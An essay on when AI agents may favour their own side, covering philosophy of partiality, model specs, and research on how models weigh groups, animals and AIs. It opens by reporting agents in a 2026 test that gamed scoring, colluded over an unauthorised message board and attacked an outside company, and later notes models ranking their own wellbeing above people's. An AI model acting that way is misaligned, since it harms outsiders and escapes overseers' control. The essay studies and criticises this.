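In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a security test shared a message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on an outside company, the AI platform Hugging Face. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), used an AI to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the peak, and reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The AI classified 97 as wanting information about how the test was scored and 21 as wanting to help their "peers" or the collective. An agent could have several reasons, and the researchers did not check the classifications closely.

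Training that rewarded cheating could explain much of this behaviour, even if the agents had no loyalty to a group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that increasingly complex cheating had earned rewards in a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The agents also rarely gave up, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed on the message board came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved. A lone agent determined to get a high score might have ignored the company's losses in the same way.

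Other explanations do involve the group. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began when agents generalised from training in which they were allowed to work together. Agents also adopted one another's goals. When one hesitated because the company was not part of its task, another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. This may have been closer to following instructions than to loyalty, much as Chen's agents followed what they saw members of their group do.

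The best evidence of concern for the group comes from agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. Wijk and colleagues quote several that described this as altruistic or useful to their peers. But some of them believed they had already spoiled their own chances and so had little to lose, which makes their behaviour weaker evidence of concern for others.

These explanations are compatible, and in all of them the agents gave very little weight to the outside company. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this seldom changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. Running the same model on the same impossible tasks, with the same opportunity to attack but no contact with other agents, would show how much of the harm depended on having peers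 to help.

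## When may an AI put its own side first?

Few people would defend the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which gave almost no weight to an outside company's interests. But that doesn't mean an agent should give everyone's interests equal weight. People hire lawyers to argue their side of a case and estate agents to get them a good price. A tenant whose agent negotiates the rent that is best for tenant and landlord combined has reason to feel let down. Philosophers have long argued about when people may favour their own side, and only some of their arguments apply to AI.

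### Why favour anyone?

In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), Bernard Williams discussed a man who can rescue only one of two people, one of whom is his wife. If he saves her only after checking that morality permits husbands to do so, he has had, in Williams's phrase, "one thought too many". Williams held that attachments like this give people their reasons for living, so they would have no reason to obey a moral rule that required them to give up an attachment whenever doing so would produce more good overall.

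In *Relationships and Responsibilities* (1997), Samuel Scheffler made the related argument that valuing a friendship for its own sake partly means seeing the friend's needs as giving them a claim on you that a stranger's needs don't. On this view, someone who never recognised such a claim would not really have friends.

Neither argument fits a scheduling agent well. It has no marriage, and its life would not become pointless if it treated the patients of clinics A and B as equals. A developer could train it to identify with clinic A, but it would be odd to create that attachment and then use it to justify favouring clinic A.

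A better argument is that the agent may favour the people it serves because they may favour themselves. A patient may put her own scan ahead of a stranger's, and she may ask someone else to press her case. But she can't give the agent a permission she doesn't have, so if it would be wrong for her to lie to clinic B to get the slot, it is also wrong for the agent to lie on her behalf.

Partiality can also be a sensible division of labour. In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), Robert Goodin argued that special duties are often a way of sharing out duties that we owe to everyone. Swimmers, for example, are safer when one lifeguard is responsible for them than when everyone on the beach is. Clinic A's agent can read its own patients' records but not clinic B's, so it is well placed to speak for its own patients but badly placed to judge the needs of clinic B's. A patient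 may also trust an agent that is on her side enough to tell it about an embarrassing symptom, and she might keep quiet if she expected it to use the information for whoever needed the scanner most.

### The case for counting everyone

Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) is the best-known argument on the other side. Singer argued that anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes, and that we have the same duty to people dying of hunger far away because distance makes no moral difference. On this view, a patient's registration at clinic B is no better a reason than distance to give her pain less weight.

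Utilitarians such as Singer can still accept Goodin's lifeguard example. They think partiality is justified, but only when it leads to better results for everyone. So if some swimmers have no lifeguard, a lifeguard assigned to other swimmers can't ignore them on the ground that they are someone else's job.

When agents each favour their own group, every group can end up worse off, as Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two clinics each have an agent that controls one scanner slot, and each slot is worth 4 to a patient of the clinic that controls it and 6 to a patient of the other. An agent that cares only about its own patients keeps its slot, because keeping it is worth 4 to them whatever the other agent does. If both agents keep their slots, each clinic's patients get 4, whereas they would get 6 if both gave their slots away. Two agents that can make a binding deal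 would swap, so partiality does less damage where agreements are enforceable. Without a deal, each agent gives up its slot only if it gives the other clinic's patients more than two thirds of the weight it gives its own.

Williams would reply that strict impartiality is too demanding for people. That objection applies only weakly to an agent with no projects of its own, but it applies more strongly to the agent's users. A fully impartial assistant would keep overruling the person it worked for, and its developer would in effect decide whose needs came first. OpenAI gives a similar reason for not training its models to choose which instructions to obey based on their benefit to society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

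What Scheffler calls the distributive objection is harder for defenders of partiality to answer. Special duties give extra help to people who already benefit from belonging to a group, while people outside it may have less to start with. If clinic A is the richer clinic, its patients already have better doctors, and they also get a better agent to compete for the scanner.

An AI agent's partiality therefore seems to depend mostly on its role, so it is easier to justify when that role is part of an arrangement that also protects outsiders.

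### Limits on a partial agent

Giving outsiders' welfare a positive weight is one way to protect them. Scheffler proposed something close to this in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), where he argued that people may multiply their own interests by some number when weighing them against everyone else's. Doubling one's own interests is the same as giving everyone else's a weight of 0.5.

Shelly Kagan pointed out in 1984 that if the multiplier lets me keep 10,000 dollars that would have saved a stranger's life, it seems also to let me kill someone to gain 10,000 dollars, since the gains and losses are the same. The scanner case has a milder version of this problem. At a weight of 0.5, clinic A's agent may keep a free slot that is worth 4 to its own patient and 6 to a B patient. The same calculation also lets it cancel a B patient's existing booking to make room for its own patient.

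Fixed duties, such as not deceiving or injuring outsiders, rule out the cancellation no matter how much clinic A would gain. They require very little else.

A fair procedure takes the decision away from the partial agent. Suppose each clinic has its own agent and a neutral scheduler gives the slot to the patient who would benefit most. Clinic A's agent can then argue as hard as it likes, within the rules, without deciding the outcome. (A scheduler that gave the clinics alternate turns would also be fair, but would sometimes choose differently.)

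These limits give different answers in four situations:

| Situation | Weight of 0.5 on outsiders | Duties not to deceive or injure | Neutral scheduler hears both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free slot is worth 4 to A and 6 to B | A gets it (4 against 3) | A may take it | B gets it |
| A could gain 4 by cancelling B's booking, worth 6 | A cancels it (4 against 3) | A may not cancel it | B keeps it |
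| Only B can use a free slot, and only A's agent knows about it | A's agent tells B | A's agent may stay silent | Nothing happens unless the rules require agents to report free slots |
| A free slot is worth 4 to A and 20 to an emergency patient from neither clinic | The emergency patient gets it (10 against 4) | A may take it | The emergency patient is not considered |

The weight works best in the last two situations, where an outsider needs help that no rule requires, and worst in the second, where the duties and the scheduler both protect the B patient. Raising the weight above two thirds would fix the second situation, but the agent would then also have to give up the free slot in the first, where many people think it is entitled to put its own patient first.

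Fixed duties can also work against outsiders. If clinic A's agent could get the emergency patient scanned only by lying to clinic B's agent, the weighted sum would justify the lie, but the duty would forbid it. A developer may still prefer the duty, because an agent that lies whenever its own calculation supports it is hard to trust.

The three limits can be combined, though giving weight to outsiders' interests can interfere with a procedure for deciding between the sides. Suppose clinic A's agent plays down its patient's needs out of concern for clinic B, while clinic B's agent argues its case in full. The scheduler then gets a distorted comparison, and the slot may go to the wrong patient. When the procedure works well, an advocate can do more good by making an honest case for its own side than by also trying to judge between the sides.

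### When only one side has an advocate

Lawyers have long relied on the adversarial defence of partiality. In a 1958 report for the American Bar Association, Lon Fuller and John Randall argued that someone who hears a case without advocates tends to settle too early on a familiar answer. Two committed advocates keep the question open until the judge has heard the best case for each side. So a lawyer who ignores the other party's interests still serves justice, because another lawyer represents that party.

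The defence depends on that other lawyer. Suppose the neutral scheduler knows only what the two agents tell it:

benefit the scheduler hears about = real benefit × share of the case that the agent gets across

If both agents make their case in full, the scheduler compares 4 with 6 and gives the slot to the B patient. If clinic B has a cheaper agent that gets across only half of its case, the scheduler compares 4 with 3 and gives the slot to the A patient. If clinic B has no agent, it compares 4 with 0. The B patient gets the slot only if her agent gets across more than two thirds of the case. If clinic A's agent made the decision alone, it would likewise have to give her welfare a weight of more than two thirds for her to get the slot. A weak advocate therefore harms her as much as a low weight would, even though the scheduler is impartial and nobody has lied.

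Legal ethics limits how far a lawyer may favour a client when the other side is absent or has no lawyer. Under the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, a lawyer who appears before a judge without the other side present must disclose all material facts, including those that hurt the client. A lawyer who deals with someone who has no lawyer must not pretend to be neutral. By the same reasoning, if clinic B's agent is offline, clinic A's agent should tell the scheduler what it knows about the condition of clinic B's patient.

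In *The Adversary System Excuse* (1983), David Luban argued that the adversary system excuses much less than lawyers suppose, even when both sides have a lawyer. The excuse is strongest in criminal trials, where a zealous defence protects an individual against the power of the state. In a dispute between a large company and a poor tenant, a zealous lawyer for the company may only add to its advantage. AI agents could narrow this gap because they cost far less than lawyers, but they could also widen it if the richer side buys a much stronger model.

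Better agents for both clinics would not help the emergency patient, and might make things worse. Two skilled negotiators could divide all the slots between their clinics and leave none for anyone else. Someone would have to hold slots back for emergency patients or give them their own representative, as courts do for children in some custody cases. Where nobody has done so, the clinics' agents cannot claim that someone else is looking after these patients, and have to give their needs some weight.

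### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

A scheduling agent gets some of its limits from the clinic and others from the company that trained the model. OpenAI sets out limits for its models in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list four updates to the spec between September 2025 and August 2026, and a larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

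The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is organised around five values, two of which bear on outsiders. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected". That phrase covers clinic B's patients as well as clinic A's, but attending to a B patient's circumstances could mean anything from answering her politely to giving her the slot. OpenAI also calls another value, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation of its approach, and leaves developers and users to direct the model's work.

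In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. A contested scanner slot is one such difficult case.

The version that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October 2025 has more detailed rules, though some of the wording may have changed since. Under these rules, models should consider the likely preferences of third parties when they interpret an instruction, and favour actions that cause little disruption to "non-users". Whatever the developer or user wants, a model must not, for example, reveal private information about people, or discriminate by protected traits such as race unless the law or the context requires it. Being registered at clinic B is not a protected trait,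 so the fairness rule does not stop an agent from putting clinic A's patients first.

Anthropic released its constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes it as a set of high-level values that inform a model's response without dictating it precisely. When Claude weighs outsiders' interests, Anthropic wants it to consider factors such as how likely and how severe a harm is. The constitution doesn't specify how much a user's interests should count relative to an outsider's, so it again leaves the balance to the model's judgment.

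The two companies differ more clearly on lying to outsiders. In OpenAI's October 2025 text, by default a model should not mislead third parties, but explicit instructions from a developer or user can override this. In one example, a developer tells a chatbot to deflect questions about which model it is built on, and OpenAI marks the evasive answer as correct. In March 2026 OpenAI still described truthfulness as a default that only explicit instructions can override. Anthropic comes closer to a fixed duty, since it wants Claude to almost never lie to anyone and lists refusing to deceive or harm third parties on a client's behalf among the standards of a good professional.

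Suppose clinic A's manager instructs the agent to falsely tell clinic B that the scanner is broken. Claude should refuse. The honesty rule in OpenAI's 2025 text would not by itself require refusal, though the agent might still have to refuse if the lie were illegal or dangerous.

Both companies also limit what a model may do for outsiders on its own initiative. OpenAI's 2025 text bars models from acting as enforcers of law or morality, which includes whistleblowing. If a user reports a stranger lingering outside the house, the model should advise calling the emergency services, but OpenAI considers it overstepping for the model to contact the police itself. Anthropic asks Claude to take special responsibility for harm it causes, but much less for preventing harm that nobody has asked it to address. For now, it also wants Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing almost entirely. An agent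 that finds clinic A's staff cheating clinic B can therefore object and refuse to take part, but clinic B may never find out. These rules guard against a model acting on a mistaken suspicion, but they also leave outsiders dependent on whoever oversees the agent.

A model could favour its own developer. OpenAI bars its models from pursuing revenue for the company as a goal. In its example, a user who is short of money is wondering whether to pay for ChatGPT, and the model should say that the free plan may be enough. Models should also write a critique of OpenAI if a user asks for one.

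The 2025 text still gives OpenAI's interests some weight. It includes the company among those whose preferences help a model to interpret instructions, and one of its stated aims is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI explains that such aims should help to resolve ambiguities but are not direct instructions to the model. Anthropic's position is similar. Claude may weigh legal, financial and reputational harm that its own conduct would cause Anthropic, but should otherwise give the company's interests no special weight when it helps or advises people. An exception for reputational harm could be applied very broadly, since almost any embarrassing answer might qualify.

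OpenAI's 2025 rules on other AI agents are mainly about control. A model that delegates work must make sure its sub-agents stay within the limits the user agreed to and stop when told. Text returned by tools has no authority by default, so clinic B's agent can't give clinic A's agent orders by putting them in a message.

Anthropic also tells Claude to treat instructions from an agent that isn't its principal as information, not commands. It says Claude should be courteous to agents that are courteous in return, and may be suspicious of those that seem hostile. If the agents around it drift towards something harmful or deceptive, Claude should not go along, even if they are copies of itself. So clinic A's agent should not bargain more softly just because clinic B's agent is also a Claude. In Cassel's experiments, Claude often fell short of this even-handedness, sharing more with coworkers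 labelled as Claude.

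## Would identifying with all of humanity leave anyone out?

One remedy for an agent that neglects outsiders is to give it a larger group. An agent that identified with all of humanity would count clinic B's patients and the emergency patient as members of its group. Anthropic suggests something similar in its constitution, writing that Claude need not feel like an outsider to human civilisation or see humans and AIs as opposing camps. Social psychologists have tried the same remedy on people since the 1980s. It can turn rivals into fellow members, but it does less for anyone still outside the larger group.

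### Two groups become one

Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio built on self-categorization theory to develop the *common in-group identity model*, a method for reducing bias by redirecting favouritism rather than removing it. Members of two groups may come to think of themselves as one larger group because they share a goal or are reminded of what they have in common. Gaertner and Dovidio expect them to then show former outsiders the favouritism they used to reserve for insiders.

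In a 1989 experiment, Gaertner, Dovidio and colleagues formed small groups of students and then brought them together in pairs. They arranged the meetings so that the students felt like one group, two groups or separate individuals. The first and last arrangements both reduced bias. Students who felt like one group came to like the former outsiders more, while those who felt like individuals came to like their former fellow members less. In the scanner example, the first change gives more weight to clinic B's patients and the second gives less weight to clinic A's.

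Mark Levine and colleagues tested whether identifying with a larger group also changes how people act. In *Identity and Emergency Intervention* (2005), they asked Manchester United fans to write about either their team or football fans in general, then sent them to another building. On the way, each fan saw an actor running, who fell and clutched his ankle. He wore a Manchester United shirt, a shirt of their rivals Liverpool, or a plain shirt. The table shows how many fans stopped to help.

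| Runner's shirt | Fans who had written about their team | Fans who had written about football fans |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester United | 12 of 13 | 8 of 10 |
| Liverpool | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Plain | 4 of 12 | 2 of 9 |

Thinking about football fans led participants to count the Liverpool supporter as part of their group, but it didn't help the runner in the plain shirt. The samples are very small, but that runner is in much the same position as the emergency patient, who gains nothing if the two clinics only learn to see each other as colleagues.

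### Feeling close to everyone

Some people identify with humanity without any prompting. McFarland, Webb and Brown (2012) measured this in *All Humanity Is My Ingroup* with nine questions, such as "How close do you feel to each of the following groups?" People answer each question for their community, their country and people all over the world. A statistical adjustment removes the part of the worldwide score that the community and country scores predict, so people don't score highly just because they feel close to every group.

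The idea came partly from research on people who rescued Jews during the Holocaust. According to *Identification With All Humanity as a Moral Concept and Psychological Construct*, the quality the rescuers most often shared was a sense "of belonging to one human family".

McFarland and colleagues found that people who scored high on identification with all humanity were more willing to give to international relief. *Perceived parenting and identification with all humanity* reports that these scores correlate at about 0.5 with empathic concern and at −0.3 to −0.6 with ethnocentrism, authoritarianism and a preference for social hierarchy. *Global human identification* reports that Americans with high scores were also more motivated to wear masks for other people's sake during the COVID-19 pandemic.

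These correlations don't show that the identity causes the behaviour. Sparkman and colleagues tested for a causal effect in *Does Activating the Human Identity Improve Health-Related Behaviors During COVID-19?* by prompting Americans to identify with humanity. The prompts strengthened the bond people felt with humanity but not their concern for it. They had no effect on people's intentions to wear masks or keep their distance, or on how hard people worked at a task that would get masks for others.

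The questionnaire may explain why. Reysen and Hackett, in *Further Examination of the Factor Structure and Validity*, found that it measures both caring about people everywhere and feeling that one belongs to the same group as them. The caring part strongly influenced the links with other attitudes, so a sense of membership may have little effect without concern for the people in the group.

Sparkman and colleagues found a stronger stated bond but no change in conduct, and a developer who trained a model to call itself part of humanity might get the same result. Hao and Ho's work gives some reason to expect conduct to change too, because their models became more protective of whatever they were trained to identify with, though only in hypothetical choices about the models themselves.

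### Who stands for humanity?

Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel pointed out in 1999 that a shared identity can create a new reason to look down on others. Members of a subgroup tend to take themselves as the model for the whole group, which psychologists call *in-group projection*. They then judge other subgroups by that model and conclude that they fall short. Suppose the two clinics merge, and clinic A's staff think of a normal patient as one who books through an app and describes symptoms in fluent English. Clinic B's patients now belong to the group, but clinic A's staff see them as poor examples of it.

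The obvious risk for a language model is that "humanity" comes to mean the people who wrote most of its training data. Models express the values of people in Western countries more than those of any other population. An earlier comparison found that two Chinese models expressed collectivist values and two American models expressed individualist ones, but *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese models.

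However, a model may express one country's values without favouring its people. Kerche and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to make 20.3 million comparisons between places and concluded that it systematically favours the Global North. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five other models similar questions, such as which of two countries has "better vibes". On subjective questions, the models from Mistral, Qwen and Anthropic leaned towards the Global South. All five leaned more towards the Global South when they answered a question as part of writing a video script than when they were asked the question on its own.

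Thinking about the diversity of the larger group can partly remedy projection. Sven Waldzus, Mummendey and colleagues found in 2003 that Germans were less inclined to see Germans as the typical Europeans after thinking about how diverse Europe is. A developer could likewise train a model on descriptions of humanity that don't present any one kind of person as typical.

Subgroups may also resist being absorbed into a larger group. Matthew Hornsey and Michael Hogg found in 2000 that science and humanities students showed more bias against each other when the experimenters stressed only their shared university than when they also stressed the two faculties. Gaertner and Dovidio propose a *dual identity*, in which people keep their own group identity and also belong to the larger group. That can bring projection back, because people who identify strongly with both groups are often the most inclined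 to see their own as the model for the larger one.

The people an agent serves may have faculty pride to protect, even though the agent has none. If many of clinic B's patients fast during Ramadan, an agent that treats everyone as interchangeable humans may keep offering them appointments they can't use.

### Whose lives do models count for less?

The best-known evidence on how models weigh different people comes from Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave models many pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country or another, and made them pick one. They then gave each outcome a utility score, so that a larger gap between two scores predicted a more consistent choice, and fitted a curve for each country:

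utility of saving N lives = a × ln(N) + b

Two sets of lives are worth the same to the model if it assigns them equal utility. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist's life. In the scanner example's terms, an American life has a weight of about 0.1 relative to a Japanese one. GPT-4o also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above American lives.

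In-group projection would predict the opposite, since Americans wrote so much of the text these models were trained on. A preference for helping the poor might explain Pakistan's position but not Japan's.

The formula can also turn a slight preference into a dramatic exchange rate. If two countries have the same value of *a*, then:

lives in country X worth one life in country Y = e^((b for Y − b for X) ÷ a)

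*a* measures how strongly the model's preferences depend on the number of people saved. Suppose *b* is 0.5 higher for Y than for X. If *a* is 1, one life in Y is worth about 1.65 in X. If *a* is 0.2, it is worth about 12, even though the model's preference between saving one person in X and one in Y hasn't changed. An extreme exchange rate may therefore mean that the model's preferences depend only weakly on the number of people saved.

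In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell suspected that GPT-4o ranked nationalities only because it had to choose. They had it compare 11 countries on a scale with no neutral answer and got a hierarchy. When they added a neutral answer, GPT-4o picked it every time. Other models also use such answers when they can. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked for their preferences, and did so between 48 and 100 per cent of the time.

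Mazeika and colleagues partly anticipated the objection that a forced choice can exaggerate a preference. A model with no preference often picks whichever option comes first, so they asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers, which makes such a model's choices come out as a tie. This doesn't detect a model that uses nationality to break ties, but if that model otherwise valued all lives equally, it would still save ten Americans over one Japanese person. The neutral answers may also reflect what GPT-4o has learned to say about equality, so a neutral option can hide a preference.

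The rates also vary with the task the model is doing. Trhlik and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad order of outcomes hardly changed, but for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across these settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Rankings of human lives by region were among the least stable.

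The same was true of choices between people and AIs. GPT-4o had valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and other AIs' wellbeing above that of some people. In Trhlik and colleagues' experiment, when writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing a death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other three settings.

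Such rankings may not affect how well models work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found consistent rankings of nationalities, religions and species in seven newer models. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving people of one nationality, if its essay or translation won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. In a separate test, the funded outcome stayed the same and only some prompts urged the model to try hard. Judges preferred the work from those prompts 77 per cent of the time, so the models were able to do better work.

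This counts against the idea that models strive for the outcomes they rank highly. It is weaker evidence about how they would divide a scarce resource, because a model trained to write well for everyone may do so whatever is at stake. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' advice on donations did follow their preferences.

Unequal treatment isn't always unfair. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) reports that models suggest different compensation for an hour's delay in different countries. Local wages and costs justify some of this variation, although people may reasonably object to any ranking of their time.

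### The outside of the largest human group

An agent that weighed all people equally could still give animals almost no weight. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models about 1,000 statements, such as one praising a pigskin jacket. The models classed 86 per cent of the statements as speciesist, meaning that the statements discriminate by species, but only 34 per cent as morally wrong.

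In a second test, seven models chose which of two sinking boats to rescue. They nearly always saved one person over any number of dogs or pigs, even 100, and did so more consistently than human adults or children. If a model adds up welfare, that choice implies that it counts each animal less than a hundredth as much as the person. Saving the person need not show bias, since a person may have a longer life ahead and a family to support.

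The models did not simply favour humans. When Jotautaitė and colleagues described a human and a chimpanzee as equally intelligent and equally able to suffer, all seven models were neutral about which to save, while people chose the human. Five models preferred saving a more intelligent chimpanzee over a less intelligent human.

Intelligence doesn't explain everything, though. In a third test, models asked to continue sentences about killing or eating pigs, cows and chickens went along with them 59 per cent of the time on average. When the animals were cats, dogs or dolphins, the models refused 95 per cent of the time. This difference seems to reflect the line Western cultures draw between food and pets more than a judgement about the animals' minds.

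An AI agent can harm animals by doing its job. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on booking outings for customers who didn't mention animals. For example, a model could book either a bullfight or a flamenco show for a customer in Seville who wanted an authentic local spectacle. Choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7 per cent of the time, and the other nine models between 19 and 40 per cent.

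The comparison with chance is harsh, because the researchers wrote the harmful option to match the customer's request most closely. An agent that ignored animals and only tried to please the customer would score well below 65 per cent. So the results suggest indifference and show no sign of hostility. They also show that the boundary moves easily. When the system prompt described the travel company as one that cares about "the people, animals, and places" a trip affects, scores rose by 48 percentage points on average.

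Without that prompt, the models avoided a swim with dolphins in Hawaii 83 per cent of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1 per cent of the time. They tended to avoid activities whose effects on animals had received more public attention. Animals that nobody campaigns for may therefore be left out, like the runner in the plain shirt.

### Are AIs outsiders?

If AI systems turn out to have welfare, identifying with humanity would leave them out too. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson argues that people already treat AIs as outsiders for bad reasons, including prejudice against the idea of a metal mind and fear of change.

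In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that AIs are our descendants. For thousands of years, people have passed on much of what shapes behaviour through culture rather than DNA. Developers are now giving AIs human tendencies such as humour, friendship and respect for law, and AIs will pass these on to the AIs they help to build. Hanson argues that natural selection favours those who support their descendants, however strange, so fighting AIs would be an evolutionary mistake. He compares the fear of AI to stopping anyone from leaving Earth in case people in space one day outnumber those who stayed behind.

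The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), replies that the charge of prejudice assumes what it needs to prove. Fearing AIs more than future humans is arbitrary only if AIs are no more likely to kill people, seize power or create a worthless future. Similarly, it isn't bigoted to fear a neighbour who likes murder. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the fact that AIs will fit into the human economy to the conclusion that they will share human values. Laws that protect people may also stop working once AIs hold most of the power.

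Carlsmith also distinguishes caring about an AI's welfare from giving it power. Many of the people most worried about AI readily accept that a sentient AI's happiness would matter, whatever it was made of. Someone can give full weight to an AI's suffering and still refuse to let it run the country, just as an agent can give weight to the interests of clinic B's patients without taking orders from them.

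Hanson has a stronger point about future people. Human values have changed greatly since ancient Greece, and Hanson doubts that reasoning drove most of the change. If they keep drifting, our distant descendants may be as alien to us as any AI. Carlsmith replies that if their values would horrify us even after careful reflection, we have more reason to influence the future. But Carlsmith shares some of the discomfort about controlling what later generations care about, and thinks it should apply to AIs too.

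One reader of Carlsmith's essay sided with Hanson on a different point, arguing that clever people could band together against everyone else but don't, because they don't see themselves as a group. The reader suggested that AIs may not band together either. The experiments with AI and human labels give this some support, since models favoured AI as a group less than they favoured a colour group.

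Others think an AI should be on our side. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. He thought it fair to ask a human who was tempted to agree, "Which side are you on?" This argument depends on the listener being human, so it gives an AI no reason of its own to prefer people, though it may give people a reason to build AIs that do.

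The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed something similar in *Human Compatible* (2019), where a machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences. Animals and AIs would count only as far as people care about them. On that view, the travel agents that booked bullfights made a mistake only if people care more about bulls than the customers' requests suggested.

### Concern that doesn't depend on membership

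Peter Singer defends an impartial view in which moral consideration depends on what someone can suffer or enjoy, regardless of which group they belong to. The table compares this view with two kinds of group membership.

| What brings someone inside | Clinic B's patient | Person not yet born | Pig | AI that can suffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being human | Inside | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| Inheriting human culture, as Hanson suggests | Inside | Inside | Outside | Inside, if it learned from people |
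| Being able to suffer | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |

Hanson's criterion includes the AI but excludes the pig, which shares far more of our biology than the AI does but almost none of our culture. The ability to suffer is the only criterion that includes everyone in the table, though it doesn't settle how much each should count or whether any AI belongs in the last column.

In people, identifying with all of humanity is only loosely related to accepting impartial beneficence, the principle that we should help others regardless of who they are. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* treats this identification as a feeling, not a moral view, and reports a correlation of 0.33 between it and agreement with the principle. Someone can therefore have the feeling without accepting the principle, or the reverse.

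Membership in humanity has an advantage over any test of ability because it includes newborn babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities as fully as anyone else. In Jotautaitė and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the models preferred to save the more intelligent of two humans, and did so more strongly than people did. An agent that used intelligence instead of membership to decide whom to care about might therefore begin to neglect disabled patients, even as it stopped neglecting chimpanzees.

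A test based on suffering would avoid this, because the experiment described both humans as equally able to suffer. But an agent may confuse the two abilities, especially if it judges suffering by how well a patient can describe it. A developer could guard against this by giving every human full weight without any test, and then extending concern to other beings according to their ability to suffer.

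## How can favouritism be detected and reduced?

Before testing Clinic A's agent for favouritism, the clinics have to agree on how much preference it may show its own patients, since it may have good reasons for many of the bookings that favour them. Lee notes that any difference in how agents treated Kappas and Tilons was unwarranted because those labels carried no information, whereas real group membership can be a fair reason to treat people differently. If the two clinics have agreed to share the scanner by medical need alone, for example, any effect of a patient's clinic on the booking counts as favouritism.

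### An audit of the scanner agent

The auditor starts by writing matched cases in which two patients, one from each clinic, want the same slot. The auditor runs each case twice, swapping the patients' clinics the second time and changing nothing else. An agent that follows medical need picks the same patient both times, while one that favours clinic A may pick whichever patient belongs to A.

Suppose the agent picks the same patient both times in 270 of 300 cases. In another 22 it picks the clinic A patient both times, and in 8 the clinic B patient. If the clinic made no difference, those 30 cases should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would occur by chance only 1.6 per cent of the time. This comparison, called McNemar's test, is sensitive because it ignores the cases decided by medical need. Clinic A's patients got only 52.3 per cent of the slots overall, which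 looks close to fair.

Next, favouring clinic B has to mean a loss for clinic A. The label effect in Chen's experiments was much larger when agents had nothing to lose, so an audit without such losses could exaggerate the problem. The auditor can then raise the B patient's benefit step by step until the agent switches. If a slot is worth 4 to the A patient and the agent switches when it is worth 8 to the B patient, the agent gives B's benefit a weight of 0.5 relative to A's. The auditor can also include a few slots that only B patients can use, to see whether the agent is indifferent or hostile to them.

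The auditor then repeats the test with and without a working history, and with new names for the referring doctors, who appear in the history. These are invented results from five such runs:

| Run | Clinic shown | Working history | Doctors' names | Slots that go to A's patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Original | 50% |
| 2 | Yes | No | Original | 54% |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Original | 66% |
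| 4 | No | Yes | Original | 64% |
| 5 | No | Yes | New | 51% |

The history adds 12 points (run 3 compared with run 2). Hiding the clinic in run 4 barely reduces the preference, because the agent remembers which doctors work where. The preference disappears in run 5, when the agent can no longer recognise the doctors.

Finally, the auditor records who received each action, since a count of actions alone would have missed the bias in Lee's agents. For example, a scheduling agent might offer another date in half of its refusals but make most of those offers to clinic A's patients. The record should also include emergency patients and how long people eventually waited, since small favours can add up.

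### How many decisions are enough?

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a working history raises clinic A's share of slots from 50 to 60 per cent. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80 per cent power. The number of decisions needed in each condition is roughly:

decisions = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

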